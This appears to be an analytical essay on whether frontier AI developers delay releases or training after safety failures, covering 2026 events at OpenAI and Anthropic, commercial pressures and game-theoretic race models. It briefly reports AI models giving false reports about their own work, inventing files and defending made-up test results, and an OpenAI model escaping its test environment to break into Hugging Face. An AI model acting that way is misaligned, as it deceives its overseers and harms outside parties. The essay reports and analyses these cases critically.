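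Holding a model back can add to the danger. A developer that repairs a model has to run it many more times, first to find the cause of the fault and then to repeat the audit, so a model with a known fault spends more hours in a test environment. Those hours add little danger if the environment is secure, but OpenAI's environment failed in July, and a restriction failed again in September.

Delaying a release still protects people from other harms. It keeps criminal customers from using the model, and it keeps a deceptive model away from the millions of people who might rely on its reports. A lead can also help with harm during training, but the developer has to use it earlier. OpenAI did this in August and September, when it stopped its training runs and rebuilt the systems around them. A company that stops training gives up more, because it loses progress on its next model as well as sales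 of the current one. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepted this in principle when GPT-6 Astra came out. He said developers must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling if they aren't confident enough about safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

### Models that may never reach the market

By November 2026 it had become plausible that developers would never release some of their models. GPT-6.1 Astra is one example, since OpenAI went straight to its successor. The frontier models whose general release Anthropic postponed that month might also never be released. By the time the safeguards against misuse are good enough, the developer may have a better model that it would rather sell.

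A developer can still benefit from a model it never releases. It can reuse the base model, as OpenAI planned to do, and turn the failures into tests for the next version. If the model is safe enough for internal use, researchers can keep working with it. Rivals and the public would then see a smaller lead than the developer has.

A model can still do harm if it isn't released. Somebody could steal its weights as long as the developer keeps it, and if employees still use it, it could misbehave as the long-running model did. People Matters describes a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they advance past each new threshold of capability. This would mean not building some models until those safeguards exist.

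## What waiting costs, and the pressure to release

It is hard to say what OpenAI lost by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because selling a deceptive model would have caused it losses too. The losses from a delay are easier to estimate when no failed audit forced it, since the developer chose to accept them in exchange for extra time.

GPT-4 is an early example. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and further training. GPT-4 had a year-long lead, so OpenAI could probably have waited twice as long and still come first. Of the eleven later record-setting models from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro, only o3 stayed ahead of its rivals for at least seven months.

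### Four months of Claude Mythos

Anthropic lost more from a shorter wait in 2026. Amodei said it had planned to release Claude Mythos in February but took four more months to build safeguards against misuse, according to a Russian news report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). In an October post on X, he wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, as quoted by Tech Trenches, a software developer's blog. In a November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he links this claim to a post on X, probably the same one.

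His estimate fits the public scores fairly well. Epoch's September data put Fable 5 less than a point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro when Anthropic released it in June. The frontier rises by about 4.7 points in four months, so a model as good as Fable 5 would have been roughly 5.5 points ahead in February, a lead of nearly five months. This is probably an upper limit, because Anthropic had four months to improve its models after February, and whatever it could have released then was presumably weaker. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept first place on the index with three successive models.

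Safety may not have been the only reason for the wait. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes drafts of Anthropic's announcement that leaked in March. According to the drafts, Anthropic believed Mythos was far ahead of every other model in hacking ability, and planned to give it first to a small group of customers who would evaluate its uses in cybersecurity. But the drafts also described the model as very expensive to run, and Anthropic wanted to make it much more efficient before a general release.

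OpenAI told investors that Anthropic simply lacked the computing power, according to Analytics Insight's *Claude Mythos Delay Sparks Debate on Compute Limits and AI Safety Concerns*. As a competitor, OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the leaked drafts make the claim at least partly plausible. If Anthropic couldn't have served Mythos to the public in February at a price people would pay, it would have had to wait for some of those months anyway, and the safeguards would have cost it less than Amodei's figure suggests.

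### Six weeks before pre-training

The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 came earlier in a model's life. Anthropic postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident or credible concern about one had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

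Anthropic had already told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new base model "for more than a month", as Tech Trenches points out. That is consistent with the six weeks in the essay, but the reasons differ. The prospectus passage was about protecting the model's weights from theft, while the essay also gives better alignment as a reason. Perhaps the plan grew in the meantime, or perhaps Anthropic chose its emphasis to suit the audience. The prospectus listed the delay among the risk factors, which also warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

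*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that industry insiders were claiming, over the weekend before the essay, that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. Anthropic has not confirmed this, and some experts think the claims are overblown. A discovery in late November could not have caused the delay, because the company had disclosed it a month earlier.

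If all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, the company would lose 1.6 points on Epoch's index at the industry's usual rate, or 3.3 points at the rate METR estimated inside the company. Fable 5.2 was seven points ahead of GPT-6 Astra, so Anthropic would lose about a quarter to a half of its lead. On the Artificial Analysis index, where Fable 5.2 was barely ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, it could lose the whole lead. The actual loss should be smaller. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges in a note to his essay that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

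Moving staff may be a greater burden than the pre-training delay, because the delay has a planned end and the moves apparently don't. Nolan reports that Anthropic had reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring indefinitely, mostly from the teams that build and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, according to Fortune (2026).

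### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, up from $91.88 at the previous close. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports this rise as 15.9%. Nolan's figure of roughly 7% is the rise when the market opened.

The 15.9% figure is not a reliable measure of how much investors value caution. The delay had been in the prospectus since October, so anyone who read it closely could account for it before trading began. The index company MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The shares had gained about 11% on the Friday before and were up by more than 3% before Monday's opening, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI's Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026).

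The share price was also very volatile. A German market report, *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), gives a low of $73.85 on 25 November and a high of $123.20 eight days later. We can say only that investors showed no sign of treating six weeks as a serious loss.

### The cost of OpenAI's pause

OpenAI has acknowledged that the pause after its model's escape in September hurt its competitive position. A complete stop of 11 days sets a developer back by at most 11 days of progress, or about 0.4 points on the index. That loss is small even compared with the two-point lead OpenAI then had over Anthropic.

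The total may have been much higher, because some work may have stopped for longer than the official pause. If Bloomberg is right that in mid-November OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, that work stopped for nearly eight weeks. Eight weeks is worth about two points, which would have been the entire lead.

### Postponed releases, postponed training and what outsiders can check

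Unlike postponing a release, postponing pre-training doesn't reduce sales immediately. Anthropic went on selling its existing models and released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, so customers will notice the six-week delay only when its next generation arrives later than it otherwise would have. Rivals, however, gain time to catch up in development. Postponing training is clearly safer in one respect, because nobody can steal or misuse a model that doesn't exist yet.

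Postponed releases are easier to verify. According to the leaked drafts, Anthropic had finished training Mythos by late March. Partner organisations used the model before the public could. This is good evidence that Anthropic held back a finished model, although it doesn't confirm that the company had planned a February release.

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its next pre-training run, or will see the run begin. The company also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

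Evaluators working inside the company could check the dates if it let them see its training plans and publish what they found. Anthropic has begun to bring in such evaluators, but thezvi writes that the developers are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Confirming the dates also wouldn't show why a company delayed a run. A company waiting for a new data centre could postpone a run by the same six weeks as a company improving its security.

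### Revenue and customers

Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45% more than in the quarter before, according to thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. This allows a rough worst case for what a delay costs in sales. Suppose that all this growth comes from new models, and that every release slips by six weeks. Revenue then follows the same curve six weeks late, and since a quarter has 13 weeks:

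share of revenue lost = 1 − 1.45^(−6/13) ≈ 16%

In a quarter like that one, the loss would be about $2.6 billion. The actual loss is probably much lower, because customers also buy more of the models already on sale.

A company that falls behind can lose the customers it already has. In 2025, two customers without long-term contracts brought in nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). thezvi considers 45% a disappointing quarter by Anthropic's standards and attributes it partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared badly with OpenAI's in practice, though summer may also be a slow season. The two companies were within two points of each other on Epoch's index all quarter, so a developer evidently doesn't have to be months behind for its sales to suffer.

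Fixed costs add to the pressure to release. Customers mostly pay Anthropic for what they use, while many of its infrastructure costs stay the same whatever it sells. The company warned investors that slow growth could therefore strain its finances and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It has signed cloud computing agreements worth around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the 12 months to September.

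These commitments are a much stronger reason to avoid falling behind for a year than to avoid waiting six weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to pay for at least two years of the agreements without any revenue. A smaller developer with little cash might have to release the same faulty model.

### Investors and employees

Companies like to show investors their best model before raising money. The Decoder predicted in March that Anthropic and OpenAI would both time their strongest releases to suit their planned share listings. Anthropic did release Fable 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading, though nobody has shown that it chose the date for that reason. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman later signalled that the company would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los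 Angeles Times.

A listed company's shareholders might demand faster releases. At Anthropic they can't force them by vote, because a single special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Shareholders can still sell, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of its employees' shares.

That gives employees a personal interest in when good news comes out. According to EconoTimes, up to 303 million restricted Anthropic securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December. At the closing price of 30 November, they would be worth about $32 billion. Employees presumably hold some of them. The essay came out two weeks before that date, when holders would especially not have wanted the price to fall sharply.

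Some employees press for more caution instead, and a company that releases a model too early risks losing the people it would need to repair the next one. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic in 2026, and that some accuse it of pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. One employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned over safety and spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

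### The fear of a less careful rival

A developer may also decide that waiting achieves nothing, because somebody less careful will release a similar model anyway. Anthropic made this argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company said that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

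Anthropic dropped its obligation to wait in the same month that, by Amodei's later account, it voluntarily began to hold back Mythos for four months. This suggests that fear of rivals makes a company reluctant to commit in advance to waiting, but does not always stop it from waiting when it has a worrying model and a comfortable lead.

GovAI's second reason for the new policy concerns the audit itself. Under the old policy, if Anthropic found that a model had crossed a higher capability threshold, it had to adopt very costly protections or even pause. This gave it an incentive not to declare the threshold crossed. The prospect of a costly delay can therefore weaken safety, because the people who interpret the test results know that a bad result would trigger the delay.

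The argument about careless rivals is weakened by the fact that every company can use it about the others. If each of three developers thinks it is the careful one, all three have a reason to release early. The argument also assumes that a company must be in first place to have influence. Amodei himself says that a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully. thezvi takes this as a reason not to race so hard.

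### Two episodes at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas earlier testers had several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That answer is fair for tests that a computer can run thousands of times, but automating those tests doesn't help find dangers that a person needs two months to think of.

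OpenAI released o3 that same month, nearly four months after announcing it in December, yet some testers had less than a week for their safety checks. By then, Google had briefly overtaken OpenAI on Epoch's index.

OpenAI was behind Google again in December 2025, when Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff two weeks after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. He told them to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and put off other work, including advertising. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within days and retook first place. The memo shows how strongly a leading developer reacts to being overtaken, but it is not evidence that OpenAI skipped any safety tests.

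OpenAI, on the other hand, was narrowly ahead on Epoch's index when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer may find it easier to be cautious when it is ahead. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, even though the new model reported less candidly on its own work. The company had probably been preparing the launch for longer than eight days, so the timing might be a coincidence. These cases fit the idea that a developer takes more risks when it is behind, but they are far too few to establish it.

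### Where the market rewards safety

A developer also loses money if it releases a bad model. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), Amodei has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, so safety and commercial success go together. He has an interest in saying this, but some of Anthropic's own customers have supported his claim.

A Tech Trenches writer who works with coding models every day went back from Claude Opus 4.6 to the older Opus 4.5 because the new model had stopped following instructions. Reddit users nicknamed Opus 4.7 "Gaslightus 4.7" because it invented files and defended test results it had made up. thezvi lists users' dislike of Opus 4.7 and its next two successors among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it also gave false reports about its own work. If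 customers punish that fault, OpenAI would have lost some of the sales it hoped to gain by releasing the model.

But customers can only punish failures they notice. They would notice a model that invents test results every week, but probably not one that behaves well in ordinary use and does something terrible once in a million sessions. They also have little reason to leave a developer whose model harms someone else. The July escape happened during a test and harmed Hugging Face and others, while the models ChatGPT users were paying for worked as before.

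Liability should make developers pay for such harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors people could sue it over damage its models cause. The risk of being sued gives a developer reason to repair a model before release. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so this risk deters it less and less as the possible disaster grows. Amodei and thezvi agree that liability alone is not enough.

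Companies also share their reputation to some extent. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident with any developer's model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company therefore suffers only part of the damage from its mistakes, and careful companies suffer too. This weakens the commercial case for one company waiting alone, though it gives all of them a reason to want rules that bind their rivals.

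Safeguards can also put customers off when they interfere with legitimate work, as the first safeguards on OpenAI's long-running model did. A repair that satisfies the auditors may therefore need weeks more work before customers are happy with it, and the developer will be tempted to save that time by loosening the safeguards.

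## What models of technology races predict

Researchers have also used race models to study how a lead affects a developer's caution. These are simplified mathematical models in which every competitor does whatever serves it best, given what the others do. They are useful for working out which assumptions allow a leader to be cautious and how much each assumption matters, but they can't forecast what a particular company will do.

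### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

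A team's payoff is 1 if it wins with a working AI, 1 − e if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s, because the leader's AI works with probability s. The second team therefore has no reason to undercut the leader if:

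s − D ≤ (1 − e)s

This simplifies to es ≤ D. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses:

s = D / e, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Their explanation is a single remark that winning wouldn't compensate the second team for the extra risk.

If e = 0.5, a leader with a lead of D = 0.2 can maintain a safety level of s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff is 0.2 either way. With a lead of D = 0.5, the leader can maintain s = 1, and the chance of disaster is zero. If the teams hated losing as much as a disaster (e = 1), the chance of disaster would be 80% with the smaller lead and 50% with the larger one.

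The most capable team always wins in this version of the race, and it takes risks only to deter a rival that never overtakes it. Halving e improves safety as much as doubling the lead, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce e by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging their projects. Losing would probably also matter less to a company in a race with no finish line, like the one Askell and colleagues described.

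### When teams know who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. They compared three cases: no team knows any team's capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. A high μ means that capability matters a lot compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions.

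Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High enmity, skill matters a lot (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity, skill matters little (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

If teams know nothing about capabilities, each has an equal chance of winning, and a small cut in safety improves that chance only slightly. But if everyone knows that two teams are almost level, a small cut in safety could decide the race, so the leader has to take large risks to stay ahead. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the largest risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes unlikely when capabilities vary widely.

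In this race model, disaster is always least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only their own, as in the second row of the table. With that row's values, when all capabilities are known, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%, because the top two teams are then usually closer in capability.

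Frontier developers are somewhere between the last two columns, because they have to guess at their rivals' unreleased models. No policy could make them completely ignorant, because they can't forget what they already know. Armstrong and colleagues concede that secrecy might make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

### Racing ahead of a safety threshold

Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once and can't react to each other, but real developers can slow down, speed up and respond to one another for years. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a race between two companies that can do this. Each chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing).

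A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, which is lower than 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The risk per unit of time, or hazard, stays the same or grows as that company gets further above the threshold. A company that races therefore outpaces the threshold, which can catch up if the company pauses.

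Each company's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing from the threshold in one number, the effective hazard. They then look for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies that neither company can improve on by changing its own. Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes:

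lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the companies race, and two companies tied at the threshold can't keep to the speed of safety. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't. Between the cutoffs, both are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each company expects the other to do.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. The leader starts exactly on the threshold with a small lead. If it expects its rival to slow down after catching up, it slows down, loses its lead and then advances alongside the rival at the speed of safety. If it expects the rival to race no matter what, slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396 per unit of initial profit, while racing immediately is worth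 0.3448. Racing is worth only 1.5% more, but a company that cares only about profit will still choose it.

Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient companies all make pacing easier to sustain. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can.

#### Hidden capabilities

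The companies in that example can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which each company's models stay hidden for a fixed time before release. A company can then race in secret for that long, and it will have a lead by the time its rival notices.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the threshold and the other values stay the same (with future profits discounted at a rate of 3, as in the example). By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company. A company that breaks away gets 0.34 if its rival notices immediately, but close to 0.42 if the rival takes very long. Pacing therefore holds only if the lag before the rival notices is short enough. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold with any lag, and if it is below the lower cutoff, pacing can't hold even with a short one.

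Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside them. In their model, companies can use this information to check that a rival is still holding back, and to punish the rival if it isn't. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model can use it only to work out how much safety they must give up to win, which is why the two papers' conclusions seem to conflict.

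The second use probably matters more in a race that lasts for years. Armstrong's result is still a useful warning about the last few weeks before two rival launches, when each company's choices are mostly fixed and a company might cut its tests short if it learns that its rival is close.

An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), gives another reason not to treat transparency as always good. In its model, a company that stops can never restart, and the danger comes only from developing stronger technology, so it ends when both companies stop. If each company sees its rival's decisions immediately, both stop by a definite point. If news of a stop travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

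Each company may suspect that the other is irrational and will never stop. A company that can detect a stop quickly then loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first. So at intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, though further improvement restores it. This means a modest gain in transparency could be worse than none. The result may not apply to temporary pauses for repair, because it depends on stops being permanent.

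### A shared danger and a private prize

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* doesn't model calendar time, so its results can't be compared with leads in months. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) does. It models a race during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research, and each chooses the share for capability research.

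In a model of a race between three AI developers, faster research leaves less time to learn how to make AI safe. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out the payoffs of all three, but only one can win the commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5.

Gan compares free competition with a common rule, which sets the same research share for every developer so as to maximise their combined payoff.

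| | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Racing and the common rule give different results for two reasons. A developer that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own research, and it improves its rivals' chances at the prize. If all developers slow down together, the danger from everyone's research falls and nobody's chance at the prize changes.

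Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that makes one more month of delay worthwhile. He measures danger as cumulative hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) (in this formula e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.72). For N developers, the racing hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In this formula, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With Gan's values, the hurdle is 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 0.083. Under a common rule, it is r, or 0.0025. Racing developers therefore reject many delays that they would all prefer to make together.

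If one developer adopts the common rule's research share alone, its two rivals slow down from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only 27% of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound everyone. The rivals' response also depends on the size of the prize. With a smaller prize, they would react to a little restraint by speeding up, and with Gan's baseline prize they would not react to it at all.

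Extra safety work can also encourage racing. When every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the racing share of capability research rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to lower the danger somewhat without slowing the race.

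#### What Gan assumes

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that result. The race model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for developers to race at this speed, but it doesn't explain from independent evidence why they would.

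The 69-month result depends heavily on the assumptions, especially the assumption that compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. Compute would grow almost 3,000-fold over 69 months, so developers can still get through the takeoff period with a research share of 0.06%. Companies that had nearly stopped improving their models might find it hard to pay for that many chips.

The calibration fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of κ then makes rational developers choose the 50% share. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, so they would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

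The relative importance of the prize is also uncertain. Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done second. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, those figures fall to 69% and 20%. The finding that one developer's restraint is a poor substitute for a common rule seems more robust, because it follows from the basic set-up, in which a lone developer can reduce only part of the danger.

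#### More competitors

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also study how the number of competitors affects safety. In their model, companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more companies, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

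In one model of a race to AGI, a company can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the number of companies is below a critical value. Above that value, companies keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the number of companies is above or below the critical value.

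Gan's race model differs in that each new developer brings its own compute, but the danger still grows as the number of developers rises from one to five. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams reduces the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Otherwise, these models agree that races with more developers are more dangerous, which is worrying because several companies can afford to build frontier models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider competition and resources together, so they don't recommend simply having fewer companies. They find that consolidation, limits on resources and commitment devices help in some circumstances.

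### An experiment on falling behind

All these results assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions.

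In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, whatever the opponent did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of experimental money, while the most a player could earn in one round was 2.4 units.

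Unsafe choices carried a risk for the winner. If a player won or tied, the chance of a setback that wiped out their earnings was:

maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, a player who won after choosing the unsafe option in half the rounds had a 45% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups behaved almost identically on average, and participants in all three groups often chose the unsafe option.

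When the researchers explored what did explain the players' choices, the opponent's last move was the best predictor. If a player was level with the opponent and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of choosing unsafe next by about 1.8 (regression coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002).

The evidence about the effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, each step of a player's lead reduced that player's odds of choosing unsafe by about 26% (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). But in a statistical model that didn't adjust for each player's first move, the reduction was 21% and not statistically significant (p = 0.113).

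The pattern also seems to depend on how the player got ahead. If a player had just chosen unsafe and the opponent safe, the estimates imply that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of another unsafe choice. This combined estimate may be noise, but it is at least a reason not to assume that a company that took risks to gain a lead will become careful once it has one.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for an effect of race position only after their original predictions had failed, and each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so their results don't establish cause and effect. In their game, an unsafe winner could lose their own money but couldn't harm anyone else, whereas the race models above are mostly about a disaster that harms everyone.

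### A leader that has just failed an audit

None of these race models includes an audit. The developers in them know from the start how dangerous each course of action is, whereas a developer whose AI model fails an audit learns something new about that model, and rivals may not find out. The race models also don't include a repair that takes a definite amount of time, though one is fairly easy to add to the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

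If a safety level of 1 means completing the repair and repeat audit, and 0 means releasing the faulty model immediately, then D is the lead divided by the repair time. With a seven-week lead and an eight-week repair, D is about 0.88. If e is 0.5, the leader can justify the full repair even though its safety margin is minus one week. If the repair takes two rounds, or 16 weeks, D falls to 0.44 and the leader can justify a safety level of only 0.88, which leaves a 12% chance of disaster.

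The leader can complete the full repair if D is at least e. When e = 1, this is the same as requiring a safety margin of zero or more, so the safety margin describes the worst case, in which rivals would rather risk disaster than come second. If rivals mind losing less, a leader can complete a repair somewhat longer than its lead, because a rival could get ahead only by releasing something very unsafe and would prefer not to.

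That is encouraging, but it assumes the rival's AI model needs the same repair. A rival whose model has passed its own audit can release it without giving up any safety, and a rival that has failed to notice a fault will believe it can do the same. Google and Anthropic both released new models while OpenAI was replacing GPT-6.1 Astra. A developer would be unwise to rely on its rivals' restraint without good reason to think they share its problem.

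*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, comes closest to describing a failed audit, because its leader can be above the safety threshold. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader slightly above the threshold pauses, or races a little further and then pauses, until safety or its rival catches up. A leader far above it keeps racing, because the wait would be too long and the danger would continue throughout. Taken literally, this implies that a developer would pause after narrowly failing an audit but keep racing after failing it badly.

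That prediction probably doesn't apply to an AI system that fails an audit before release. In the race model, capability never falls, and a pause doesn't remove the danger from what the leader has already built. A real developer can switch the system off, restrict it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. It can also shorten the wait by working on the repair, whereas the safety threshold in the race model rises at the same speed whatever the companies do. The prediction fits better if the system is already widely used and the company can't easily withdraw it.

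The version with hidden capabilities has the opposite problem. In it, unreleased AI models cause no harm, but OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company that relied on this version would pay too little attention to what its models do before release.

Gan's race model gives a rough estimate of how much a developer loses by making a repair. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of two equally advanced rivals and uses its whole lead to make the repair. With Gan's values, its chance of winning the prize falls from about 37% to 33%, and its expected payoff falls by about 5%, including the loss from arriving later. The repair would offset the fall in expected payoff if it raised the chance of getting through the takeoff period without a catastrophe from 90% to about 95%.

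Few single repairs could make that much difference. A developer that cared only about the payoffs in this race model would therefore release many faulty models, including some that are quite dangerous. But Gan leaves out the other ways a faulty model can hurt its developer, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Those may better explain why OpenAI held back a model that misreported its own work. The 5% figure is also only as reliable as the value of κ, which Gan chose to fit an assumed speed of racing.

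The experiment only weakly supports the idea that a leader is more willing to be careful. Its participants knew the exact risk of each choice and never received bad news about something they had already built. Unlike them, a company that has spent months on a model might look for reasons to doubt the audit.

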